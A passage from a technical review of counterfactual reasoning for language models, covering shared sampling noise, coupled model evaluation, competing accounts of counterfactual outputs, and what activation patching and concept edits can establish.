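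McNichols and colleagues emphasise that when the teachers found the system's version more similar, they usually found it more useful too, by 47 to 16. In the remaining cases, they preferred the minimal-edit version by 62 to 41. Similarity may make a rewrite more useful, but the system didn't produce more useful rewrites overall.

### Sharing noise between reworded questions

Shared noise can also make a model's answers to differently worded versions of a question more consistent, as de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore showed in *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025). The simplest approach uses the same noise at each position in both answers. But if one answer has an extra word near the beginning, matching words after it get different noise, as may have happened in the stories about Lyra and Maeve.

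Epidemic simulations have a similar problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes how two simulations can start with the same random numbers but use different ones for later events once an event is changed in one of them.

De Mijolla and colleagues solve this for text by recycling the noise. In the race between tokens, suppose a token wins at time *T*. Each losing token *v*, which arrives at rate *p*ᵥ, then carries its remaining wait over to the next position:

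$$E_v^{\text{new}} = E_v - p_v T.$$

Only the word the model has just chosen gets a new random number. The other words' remaining waits have the same distribution as fresh ones, as in hindsight sampling, so the probability of each answer on its own is unchanged. A word with favourable noise stays favoured until the model uses it, at whatever point in the answer that happens.

The test used 300 pairs of reworded questions, with another model rating the similarity of each pair's answers out of 100. For Llama 3 8B before instruction tuning, the average was 71.2 with independent noise, 76.7 with the same noise at each position and 80.1 with recycled noise. The instruction-tuned version was already more consistent and improved only from 85.6 to 87.4.

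### Comparing models with fewer samples

When two models answer the same question, one may do better just because it was luckier in the sampling. Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduce this luck by giving both models the same noise. Each model still gives every answer with its usual probability, so the expected difference between their scores stays the same. The variance of the difference changes according to

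$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}.$$

The covariance is positive if the models tend to be right or wrong together when they share noise. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the models answer correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise, counterfactual stability ensures that the better model is right whenever the weaker one is. The scores then differ 10% of the time, so the variance is 0.09. We therefore need 80% fewer samples for the same precision.

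The number of samples saved depends on how similar the models are. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples. The saving reached 75% for the most similar models, and there was essentially none for very different models.

Sharing noise saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of Qwen model pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on maths problems and 32% on programming tasks. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds the same dependence on correlation in an economic simulation.

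For multiple-choice questions, evaluators often don't need to sample, because they can read the probability of each option directly from the model, as Benz and colleagues acknowledge for questions with two options. Sharing noise is more useful for longer answers, whose probabilities are harder to add up. It requires the models to have the same vocabulary or a way to convert between vocabularies. It can also reduce the amount of scoring, because when two models give the same answer, the difference is zero and nobody has to score it. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) develops this idea further.

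### Why the rankings can change

Many evaluations rank models by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Unlike the average difference in scores, the win rate can depend on whether the models share noise, even with unlimited samples. Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common questions.

| Model | Accuracy on question 1 | Accuracy on question 2 | Average accuracy | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
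|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model A ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise because these win rates ignore ties. For any two models in the example, wins minus losses equals the difference in accuracy with either kind of noise, so counting a tie as half a win would give the same ranking both ways. This works because each answer is either right or wrong, and it may not work when a judge compares answers of varying quality.

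Benz and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge models' answers to 500 questions from real chatbot users. In each of three model families, sharing noise broke a tie between a model and a compressed version of it, and left the rest of the ranking unchanged. The compressed version ranked higher in the Qwen and Mistral families, while the original ranked higher in the Llama family.

Compression isn't normally expected to improve a model, so the ranking with shared noise isn't necessarily more accurate. Benz and colleagues suggest that an apparent advantage with separate noise may come from the randomness of generation. But people who use two chatbots get answers generated with separate noise, so the win rate with separate noise correctly describes how often they would prefer one to the other.

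### When the counterfactual has to be true

If we want only the average difference between two models' scores, any way of sharing the noise gives the right answer, as long as each model keeps its usual probabilities. A poor choice of sampling procedure only means we need more samples. A teacher can likewise judge a rewritten essay by reading it, whether or not the student would have written it.

Claims about what an agent would have done on one occasion are harder to check. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses the Gumbel-max model to estimate what an agent controlling a system would have reported back if the user had given it a different instruction. For the estimate to be true, the agent must have sampled its tokens the way the Gumbel-max model assumes, and the researchers need a correct model of how the system would have responded to the agent's new actions. Recording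 the agent's noise doesn't help with the second requirement, and errors in the model of the system can be as misleading as those in Oberst and Sontag's study of sepsis patients.

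## Whether a language model has one correct counterfactual output

Two samplers can draw tokens from the same distribution but imply different counterfactuals, so we can't tell from a model's outputs which counterfactual is right. Some researchers therefore look for reasons to prefer one sampler, while Beckers questions whether we should hold the random numbers fixed at all.

### Three samplers with the same probabilities

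Suppose, as in the earlier two-token example, that a change lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises that of B from 0.4 to 0.7. Each sampler in the table uses a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and the second sampler also uses a separate random number *v*.

| Sampler | Writes A before the change if | Writes A after the change if | Chance of B, having observed A |
|---|---|---|---|
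| Same number, same end | *u* < 0.6 | *u* < 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Independent numbers | *u* < 0.6 | *v* < 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Same number, opposite end | *u* < 0.6 | *u* > 0.7 | 1 |

With the first sampler, observing A means that *u* was below 0.6. Half of those values are also below 0.3, so A becomes B with probability 0.5. With the third, none of those values is above 0.7, so every A becomes B. The Gumbel-max model also gives a probability of 0.5.

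No sampler can give an answer outside this range. B has to appear in 70% of runs after the change, and at most 40% can come from runs that already had B, so at least 30% of all runs must switch from A to B. At most 60% can switch, because only 60% had A. In general, if the observed token *i* had probability *pᵢ* and another token *j* has probability *p′ⱼ* after the change, then

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_i + p'_j - 1)}{p_i} \;\le\; P(j \text{ after} \mid i \text{ before}) \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_i,\; p'_j)}{p_i}.$$

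*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes the missing information as the dependence between the noise in one situation and the noise in the other. The model's probabilities determine how likely each output is in each situation, but not how the noise in the two is related. More ordinary runs can't narrow the range of possible counterfactual answers, because each run shows what the model wrote in one situation, but not what the same noise would have produced in the other.

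The range is narrow when the observed token was almost certain, as "Paris" was in sentences about the Louvre. When the observed token was unlikely, the range is often the whole interval from 0 to 1. The uncertainty also accumulates over a long text, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

### Why a softmax points to Gumbel noise

Counterfactual stability requires that an outcome change only to one whose relative odds have risen. In the example with two tokens, 0.5 is the only value that meets this condition. With three or more tokens, a range of values usually does, so the condition alone doesn't justify using Gumbel noise.

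That argument comes from the theory of choice. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled a person's choice by giving each option a fixed score, adding normally distributed noise, and selecting the option with the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues treat a language model's sampling in the same way, with logits as the scores, and appeal to a result that goes back to John Yellott in 1977. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and choices among three or more options follow a softmax whatever the scores are, the noise must have a Gumbel distribution.

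The idea behind the theorem is fairly simple. Suppose *n* tokens have a logit of 0 and one more has a logit of *a*. The softmax gives the last token a probability of *e*ᵃ/(*e*ᵃ + *n*), which is what it would get against a single rival with a logit of log *n*. The highest of *n* noise values therefore has to behave like one noise value with log *n* added. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a noise value is below *x*, then

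$$F(x)^n = F(x - \log n) \quad \text{for every } n.$$

The only distributions with this property have the form *F*(*x*) = exp(−*c e*^(−*x*)). These are all Gumbel distributions shifted by a constant, and adding the same constant to every token's score doesn't change which token scores highest. Normal noise doesn't have the property because the maximum of *n* normal values grows much more slowly than log *n*.

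This argument is strong for anyone who accepts Thurstone's picture. It implies stability without assuming it, and it treats all tokens alike, so there is no need to order the vocabulary arbitrarily. Once we require softmax probabilities, the distribution of counterfactuals is fixed.

But the theorem doesn't show that a language model selects tokens in the way Thurstone described. Inverse transform sampling produces the same probabilities without drawing separate noise for each token. Thurstone was describing human judgement, whereas a developer can replace a language model's sampler without retraining the model. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice rests mainly on precedent and that others are possible.

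### Other mechanisms that satisfy stability

Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any other mechanism was stable for every set of probabilities. Haugh and Singal settled this with a model of breast cancer. They imagined a woman who died after her insurer had wrongly refused to pay for scans, and asked how likely she would have been to survive if it had paid. They searched all causal mechanisms that fitted the known probabilities for the lowest and highest probabilities of survival.

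In one version of her history, she had a negative test, then no more scans until she died. The possible values for the probability that scans would have saved her were all above 0.85 and within about 10 percentage points of each other. Requiring stability narrowed the range to about 5 points but not to a single value, so more than one stable mechanism must exist. In another version, doctors found and treated the cancer shortly before her death, and the range was much wider, with a lower limit close to zero.

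Haugh and Singal also show that stability can allow results it seems designed to prevent. In their example, a treatment changes the probabilities of a bad, better and best outcome from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose an untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows "bad" as the patient's counterfactual outcome with treatment, because the probability of "better" fell while that of "bad" stayed the same. The Gumbel-max model gives "bad" a probability of about 6%.

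One might hope to single out a mechanism by requiring it to preserve the observed outcome as often as possible. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove that no single mechanism can do this for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. Suppose three situations each make two of the colours red, green and blue equally likely:

- **Red or green.** Half of the noise values give red and the other half give green.
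- **Red or blue.** To preserve red as often as possible, the same half must give red again, so the other half gives blue.
- **Green or blue.** That other half must now give green, to match the first situation, and also blue, to match the second. It can't do both.

### Beckers's case for rerunning the model

Beckers argues that the counterfactual output is whatever the model might write if it were run again on the changed prompt. If a token is truly random, it has no hidden noise value to carry over to another situation, so the observed output tells us nothing about what a different prompt would have led to.

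Beckers formalises this with a causal model in which tokens are random variables with probabilities, not the results of equations with noise. The rule for counterfactuals has two parts:

1. If everything that directly causes a variable keeps its actual value, the variable keeps its actual value too.
2. If any of its direct causes changes, the variable is drawn afresh from its usual probabilities.

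In a language model, each token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, so any change to the prompt changes a cause of every output token. The second part of the rule therefore applies to every output token, and the counterfactuals have the same distribution as ordinary outputs for the new prompt. In the example with two tokens, this gives 0.7.

Pearl's levels remain distinct, because the counterfactual still describes what might have happened on a past occasion. But we can calculate it from ordinary runs, so anyone who can use a model can generate its counterfactuals without access to its logits or sampler.

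Beckers uses an example from *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) to show that the Gumbel-max model adds assumptions beyond stability. The example has three unnamed outcomes, which could be drinks that a model recommends. With the original prompt, the model recommends tea with probability 0.3, coffee with 0.4 and juice with 0.3. With the changed prompt, it recommends tea with probability 0.4 and juice with 0.6, and never recommends coffee.

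Suppose the model recommended coffee. Rerunning it gives juice with probability 0.6, but the Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Beckers objects that nothing we learned from seeing "coffee" justifies this increase. Stability doesn't require it either, since it allows any probability of juice from 0 to 0.75. Lally and colleagues raise a similar objection and propose an additional rule that an outcome which could have happened but didn't should not become more likely as a result. Here, their rule gives exactly 0.6.

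### When closeness gets in the way

Beckers accepts that replaying noise is useful for some purposes, but points out that it adds a preference for similar outputs, which can make an output harder to explain. A common way to explain an output is to find a small change to the input that leads to a very different result. For example, if removing one word from a request makes a model stop refusing it, that word helps to explain the refusal.

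Suppose that removing a word from the prompt lowers the probability of refusal from 0.6 to 0.3. If the model refused the original prompt, it complies without the word in 70% of reruns with fresh noise, but in only 50% of reruns that reuse the original Gumbel noise. Reusing the noise therefore makes the word's effect harder to find.

But reruns can also suggest effects that don't exist. If removing another word leaves the probability of refusal at 0.6, the model still complies in 40% of reruns by chance. If we replay the noise from the original refusal, the model refuses again. A single changed output is therefore evidence that the word mattered only if the noise was replayed. With enough reruns, we can tell whether the word mattered without replaying the noise, by comparing the rates of refusal before and after removing it.

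Beckers also suggests, but hasn't yet tested, a way to favour distant outputs. It would keep only outputs that differ from the original much more than the two prompts differ from each other, and that are at least as likely under the new prompt as the original output was under the old one.

### True randomness or a random number generator

Computers usually sample with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that calculates random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, rather than from a truly random source. Beckers therefore distinguishes two readings of what a language model is. The idealized reading treats each token as a truly random draw and leads to the rule of rerunning the model. On the literal reading, the model also includes the generator, its seed and the procedure that turns the generator's numbers into tokens.

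On the literal reading, a run has one definite counterfactual output once we fix all these details. Beckers thinks this makes the answer depend on things that should be irrelevant. For example, if the seed comes from the time of day, the model's counterfactual reply to another prompt may differ from the reply it would have given to that prompt a day later. Two companies that run the same model with different samplers would also get different counterfactuals.

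Beckers prefers the idealized reading because it matches what people normally mean by a language model. When a program uses random numbers, computer scientists similarly describe its probabilities without specifying the generator. According to Beckers, the Gumbel-max approach fits neither reading. It includes a sampler in the causal model, as the literal reading does, but assumes that researchers can replace the real sampler with a more convenient one without changing the model.

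### Replies open to defenders of Gumbel noise

One reply is that Beckers's rule treats an irrelevant change like an important one. In Beckers's example, 1,000 outputs are equally likely, and their probabilities stay the same when the input changes. Similarly, a user might ask for a random number from 1 to 1,000, get 412, and wonder what the answer would have been if the request had included "please". If the word makes no difference to the probabilities, stability implies that the answer would still have been 412. Beckers's rule gives 412 a probability of only 0.1%, though 412 would be certain if the prompt had stayed the same.

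Beckers's result also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Chatzi and colleagues' model has a separate variable for the list of token probabilities, which comes between the text and the token. If we add this variable to Beckers's model, it becomes the token's only direct cause. In the random-number example, the probabilities stay the same, so by the first part of Beckers's rule the answer stays 412. But in a real language model, almost any change to the prompt alters the probabilities slightly, so the token would be drawn again.

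Another reply concerns Beckers's proposal to add stability to the rule by rerunning the model and excluding any output that stability forbids. This avoids choosing a particular kind of noise. The table compares this method with the others in the drinks example, giving the probability that the model would have recommended tea after the change for each initial recommendation.

| First recommendation | Gumbel-max | Stability and Lally and colleagues' rule | Rerun | Rerun without forbidden outputs |
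|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea (30% of runs) | 87% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Coffee (40%) | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Juice (30%) | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% | 28% |

With the changed prompt, the model recommends tea 40% of the time. The first three methods match this rate on average, as they should if they describe what the same runs would have produced. The last method does not, because it removes tea from the juice runs without adding it elsewhere. Defenders of Gumbel noise can therefore argue that a causal model with explicit noise is necessary, since it guarantees that the averages match.

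The table also suggests a reply to the objection about juice. The Gumbel-max model makes tea less likely after coffee, but keeps tea more often when the language model originally recommended it (87% against 80%). But this doesn't prove that 87% is right, and Lally and colleagues' rule shows that a stable mechanism can avoid the preference for juice.

Beckers considers changes to the prompt and leaves changes to the model, such as those Ravfogel and colleagues study, for later work. If we extended Beckers's rule by treating the weights as a direct cause of every token, we would have to resample the whole continuation after editing them. We could then infer nothing about the counterfactual from the original continuation, and comparing the two wouldn't let us detect the small side effects that show up when the noise is the same. Beckers might accept this and compare the probabilities of the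 original and edited models instead.

### What evidence can settle

A system's developers can inspect its code to find out whether it used Gumbel noise, as SGLang's deterministic mode does. With a log of the seed, the temperature and any rules for excluding tokens, they could also replay a run. If a system uses inverse transform sampling instead, the literal counterfactual comes from that procedure, even though the procedure can violate stability.

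Even with a complete log, we have to choose what to hold fixed. If the seed comes from the time the model starts writing, a longer prompt might have delayed the start and changed the seed. Someone investigating an incident might want to include that effect, while someone studying prompt wording would probably want to exclude it.

For some purposes, the sampler doesn't need to be the real one. Lorberbom and colleagues wanted to estimate the average difference between two situations precisely, so they trained a mechanism to reduce the variance of that difference. Their sampler first draws a hidden category at random, then applies the Gumbel-max method with probabilities that depend on the category. Averaged over the categories, these probabilities match the original ones.

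The best mechanism depended on how the outcomes were scored. When the scores increased steadily from the first outcome to the last, inverse transform sampling had a variance of 8.14, the lowest possible, compared with 8.76 for the trained sampler and 14.02 for Gumbel-max. In a test with irregular scores, the variance of inverse transform sampling (0.91) was no lower than that of independent noise (0.83), while Gumbel-max had a variance of 0.50 and the trained sampler 0.21. No experiment could show that one of these mechanisms gives the true counterfactuals, but the one with the lowest variance is the most useful for a particular comparison.

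If the real sampler is unknown and the purpose gives no reason to prefer one mechanism, researchers can report the whole range of possible answers. Lally and colleagues derive formulas for such ranges in decision problems and use them to choose actions that do well in the worst case. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the probabilities are also uncertain. When a language model's logits are available, its probabilities are known, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the causal mechanism.

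## What each experiment changes, holds fixed and allows one to claim

The choice of sampler matters only for claims about which token a model would have drawn. Most experiments that flip a concept compare probabilities before sampling a token, so the dispute over noise doesn't affect them. The main difficulty in these experiments is showing that an edit to a vector changed the intended concept and nothing else. Researchers in both groups call their results counterfactuals, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

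### Three senses of "counterfactual"

The AlterRep paper uses "counterfactual" to mean an altered example that matches the original in every respect except one. Ravfogel and colleagues note in a footnote that their method only approximates such an example. This meaning depends only on how the two examples compare, so "The boys lock the door" is a counterfactual of "The boy locks the door" even if no model wrote either sentence.

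Other researchers use "counterfactual" to mean what a model computes after someone replaces part of its internal state. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls a value counterfactual if that part of the network would not take it on the given input without intervention. Setting a neuron to zero qualifies, even if no similar text would produce that value.

In the strictest sense, a counterfactual concerns an outcome that someone observed. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines it as the value of the whole system when we force one variable to a new value and keep the same noise. For a language model, this is the text it would have written on that occasion if the variable had been different.

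A result can be a counterfactual in one sense but not in another. If researchers edit a model's hidden states and generate a new answer with fresh noise, they have run the model with a changed state, but they haven't found out what its earlier answer would have been with that change.

### Why replacing a hidden state gives an exact answer

Suppose the layers up to the edit compute the hidden states *h* from the text *x*, the remaining layers turn *h* into next-token probabilities *p*, and a sampler uses the noise *u* to pick a token *t*:

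$$h = F(x), \qquad p = G(h), \qquad t = S(p, u).$$

Replacing *h* with *h*′ gives

$$p' = G(h'), \qquad t' = S(G(h'), u).$$

The noise affects the new token but not the new probabilities *p*′, which are the same whether we keep the original noise, draw new noise or know nothing about it. For a fixed input, the interventional and counterfactual next-token probabilities are therefore identical, and anyone with access to the model can compute them.

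*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also describes the input as a network's only source of randomness. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. On the input (0, 1), a tiny network computes the hidden values −0.34 and 0.94 and the output −1.2, which stands for "false". Setting the first hidden value to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which stands for "true". Repeating the edit on this input will always give 0.48, apart from rounding.

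Suppose that BERT gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1 in the sentence about the skater, and that AlterRep's edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. We can then say definitely that "are" would have had a probability of 0.3 in this sentence with the altered state. If someone had also drawn a word from the original probabilities and got "is", we could say less definitely what they would have drawn with the altered state. The probability that it would have been "are" is between 22% and 33%, depending on the sampler.

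We can also get an exact answer for a longer text if the text is given. The probability that an edited model would write a particular sentence is a product of next-token probabilities, so it involves no noise. We need the noise only to find out what the model would have written instead, and not even then if the model always picks its most likely token. As Beckers notes, everyone agrees that rerunning such a model on a changed prompt gives its counterfactual output.

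Averages over many sentences bring in a different uncertainty, because they depend on which sentences the researchers chose. Asiaee treats this as an ordinary sampling problem. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound (Hoeffding's) implies that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate the average to within *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 cases. AlterRep used more than twice as many sentences for each construction, but they came from templates and aren't a random sample of English. A precise average for these sentences may therefore not hold for other text.

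### The experiments compared

"Interventional" in the last column covers both the exact results for single inputs and the averages over many.

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | What comes out | How the researchers checked it | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep, Ravfogel and colleagues | One word's hidden state, along eight directions | The rest of that state, the sentence, the weights | Probabilities of "is" and "are" | Random directions; sentences where grammar predicts no change | Interventional |
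| Gradient search, Tucker and colleagues | All words' hidden states at one layer | The sentence, the weights | Probabilities of words or answers | Two target parses for each sentence | Interventional |
| MiMiC, Singh and colleagues | Hidden states of male biographies | Hidden states of female biographies | Predicted professions | Accuracy; gap between men and women | Interventional |
| Concept replacement, Lemberger and Saillenfest | The concept part of a text's hidden state | The perpendicular remainder, the classifier | Probabilities of labels | Texts with names and pronouns swapped | Interventional |
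| Reliability tests, Canby and colleagues | The hidden state that predicts the verb | The sentence, the weights | Probe outputs; choice of verb | Separately trained probes | Interventional |
| Decoded biographies, Avitan and colleagues | A biography's embedding | The encoder, the inversion model | A new biography | Human judges; decoding without an edit | Interventional |
| Edited descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | A hidden state, through its description in words | The prompt, the weights | How often each answer appears | Unedited runs; a random vector | Interventional |
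| Story replay, Chatzi and colleagues | One word of a text | The weights, the recorded noise | The rest of the text | Similarity compared with fresh noise | Counterfactual, for the sampler used |
| Sentence rewriting, Ravfogel and colleagues | The weights or hidden states | The prompt, the inferred noise | A rewritten sentence | Edit distance; mentions of Rome | Counterfactual, if the model wrote the sentence with Gumbel noise |
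| Abstract counterfactuals, Pona and colleagues | An agent's situation or a text's context | Noise behind the meaning of the output | A new action or text | Whether the meaning stays the same | Counterfactual, given the labels and the noise model |
| Essay rewriting, McNichols and colleagues | The target score | Inferred noise, scaled down | A rewritten essay | Similarity; score agreement; teachers' judgements | Neither, but a rewrite that people can judge by reading |
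| Model comparison, Benz and colleagues | Which model answers | The question, the noise | Difference in scores | Number of samples needed | Interventional |

An experiment can share noise without supporting a counterfactual claim. Benz and colleagues share it only to estimate an average more precisely, while Chatzi and colleagues need the original noise because they ask about one particular story.

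The researchers can guarantee every entry under "what stays fixed" because they leave the prompt, the weights or part of a vector unchanged. But they have to test afterwards, one property at a time, whether properties of the text such as a biography's profession or a sentence's tense also stayed the same.

### From a replaced vector to a changed concept

Suppose BERT gives "are" a probability of 0.3 when run with an edited hidden state. That is a fact about BERT, but it is an interpretation to say that BERT would have given "are" this probability if it had represented the blank as inside the clause. The interpretation can be wrong even if the edit changes both the probe's output and the verb as predicted.

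Suppose a model represents the subject's number as *c*, which is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Its hidden state is (*c*, 0, *c*), and it writes "are" if

$$2 \times (\text{second number}) + (\text{third number})$$

is positive and "is" if it is negative. The second number is zero for every real text, so only the third one matters in practice. A probe along the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 still reads *c* perfectly, because the first number equals *c*.

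If we take a plural sentence's state, (1, 0, 1), and replace its component along *v* with the one from a singular sentence, we get (0, −1, 1). The probe's output switches to singular, and the model's score falls from 1 to −1, the same score a real singular sentence would give. But the edit changed the score through the second number, which has no role in any ordinary run. It left the third number, which normally determines the verb, unchanged.

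*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, gives an example using the same direction. It concludes that an edit can change the output without confirming the proposed account of how the unedited model works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) says that activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run, assumes among other things that no such dormant pathways exist.

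Taking the new component from a real sentence, as Boguraev and colleagues did, doesn't rule out this problem, because the example also does this and still has the problem. A better check is whether the numbers that the edit changed and that later layers use also vary between ordinary singular and plural sentences. In the example, the second number never varies between them.

Tucker and colleagues' definition of counterfactual embeddings has a similar problem. They describe the edited state as what the hidden state would have been if the features that the probe uses had been different. But with a different parse, features that the probe ignores might have changed too. The gradient search doesn't model how those features depend on the parse, so it can't determine what they would have been.

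Keeping the noise fixed doesn't ensure that only the intended concept changes either. In one of the Louvre sentences from Ravfogel and colleagues, Bernard le Gendre founds the museum in Paris in 1308, while in the rewritten version Pope Hadrian founds it in Rome in 1108. If the model did sample with Gumbel noise, this is a valid counterfactual for the edit to the weights. Whether it is also a good counterfactual for the museum's location depends on whether the change of founder counts as a consequence of the move or a side effect. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such changes come either from the edit itself or from the model's associations between places and the text that tends to follow them.

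### Refusal at three levels

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often draw stronger causal conclusions than their evidence supports. They use refusal as an example to set out what an answer at each of Pearl's levels does and doesn't support.

| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the hidden states predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | The model represents refusal here |
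| Intervention | Does replacing the hidden states change how often it refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it would handle new attacks |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with a particular harmful request. Which edit would have made it refuse? | This edit would have caused refusal in this run | The same edit would work on other requests |

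They describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They use the term to mean claims about what the model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention.

Researchers can observe what the next-token probabilities would have been under the intervention by saving the prompt, applying the edit and running the model again. If the model always picks its most likely token, they can check in the same way whether it would have refused.

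Even when the model samples its output, a strong edit can make the counterfactual answer nearly certain. Suppose a single token decides between complying and refusing, the model originally complied with probability 0.6, and the edit raises the probability of refusal to 0.99. With the edit, at least 98% of the complying runs would have ended in refusal, whatever sampler the model used. For weaker edits, researchers need to either record the noise and the sampler or report a range.

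Joshi and colleagues would object that an edit alone isn't enough to produce a counterfactual. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have output if its layer-5 state had come from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching only replaces that state, and that we would also need a structural causal model to infer the hidden factors behind the original run and recompute the output.

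But the network itself is such a model. Mueller, who co-wrote the paper, wrote in 2024 that neural networks are complete causal graphs that fully explain how an input becomes an output. Once we know the prompt and the weights, there is nothing left to infer about the probabilities, and the remaining layers recompute the output. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models. The two coincide whenever the input is known, at least for outcomes that don't depend on sampling noise.

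The objection is stronger if it is that the experiment must specify what stays fixed. If we replace the layer-5 states of all the words, the later layers receive exactly what they would receive for the Colosseum, so the model answers as it does for the Colosseum and we learn nothing new about layer 5. If we replace only the last word's state, later layers can still retrieve information about the Eiffel Tower from the other words, so the answer may remain "Paris". Both results are exact, but what we can conclude from each depends on which states we held fixed.

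Joshi and colleagues are also right that we can't test whether a concept such as sentiment varies independently of topic unless we see cases where one changes and the other doesn't. Rerunning the model can't supply such cases. Lemberger and Saillenfest could check their altered states only because a program had produced the matching texts, and the classifier's predictions for the altered states and the texts didn't always agree. We can therefore know exactly how replacing a vector changes a prediction and still be wrong about the effect of changing gender.

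If adding a steering vector reliably makes a model more honest, Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers have found a way to control its behaviour, but not that the vector is the model's own variable for honesty. The vector may combine several concepts, or rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. They would want to see whether it works on other kinds of text and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

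They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers, using language models to label them under human oversight. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs. For example, they treated "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, although a paper that uses it may not be claiming anything about what would have happened in a particular run. When a paper isn't making such a claim, the weak point is usually the inference from the vector to the concept.

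### Broken chains and backup causes

Mueller describes two mistakes that researchers can make even when every individual result is exact. One is to assume that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

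AlterRep's results could involve a chain like this. The clause signal in an early layer may help produce the signal in layer 7, which affects the verb. But if later layers repair an edit to the early layer, the verb stays the same, and anyone who looked only at the verb would miss the early layer's contribution. Mueller thinks that in neural networks the first part of such a chain often doesn't affect the last, even though each part affects the next, unless all the information passes through the middle part.

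The other mistake is to overlook a cause that has a backup. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. The outcome didn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Language models contain "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. Disabling only the backup changes little, so researchers may not find it until they have disabled the main head.

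Mueller recommends testing components in combination, and activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as removing it where it is active. He writes mainly about methods that trace individual components, and leaves open how much the two problems affect methods that project out a concept.

Even if researchers find every component, they can't always combine effects measured one at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, imagine that replacing one attention head's output changes a difference between two logits by 0.5. Would the change still be 0.5 if an earlier head had also changed? Replacing one output at a time generally can't answer this, so they make two further runs. Let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be the original outputs of the earlier and later head, *a*′ and *b*′ their replacements, and *y* the difference in logits.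 They compute

$$\big[y(a',b')-y(a',b_0)\big]-\big[y(a_0,b')-y(a_0,b_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the later head's effect after the earlier head has changed, and the second is its effect when the earlier head is unchanged. If the two effects are equal, the result is zero.

Kadu and colleagues tried this on two kinds of attention head in GPT-2 Small that help it complete a sentence with the recipient's name. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a preregistered repeat with 24 new prompts also found small changes. They still call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

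The same four runs could test whether two flipped concepts act independently. For the sentence about the skater, researchers could flip the clause signal, the main subject's number, both or neither. If BERT follows the grammar, the main subject's number should matter less when the blank appears to be inside the clause, so here the result should not be zero.
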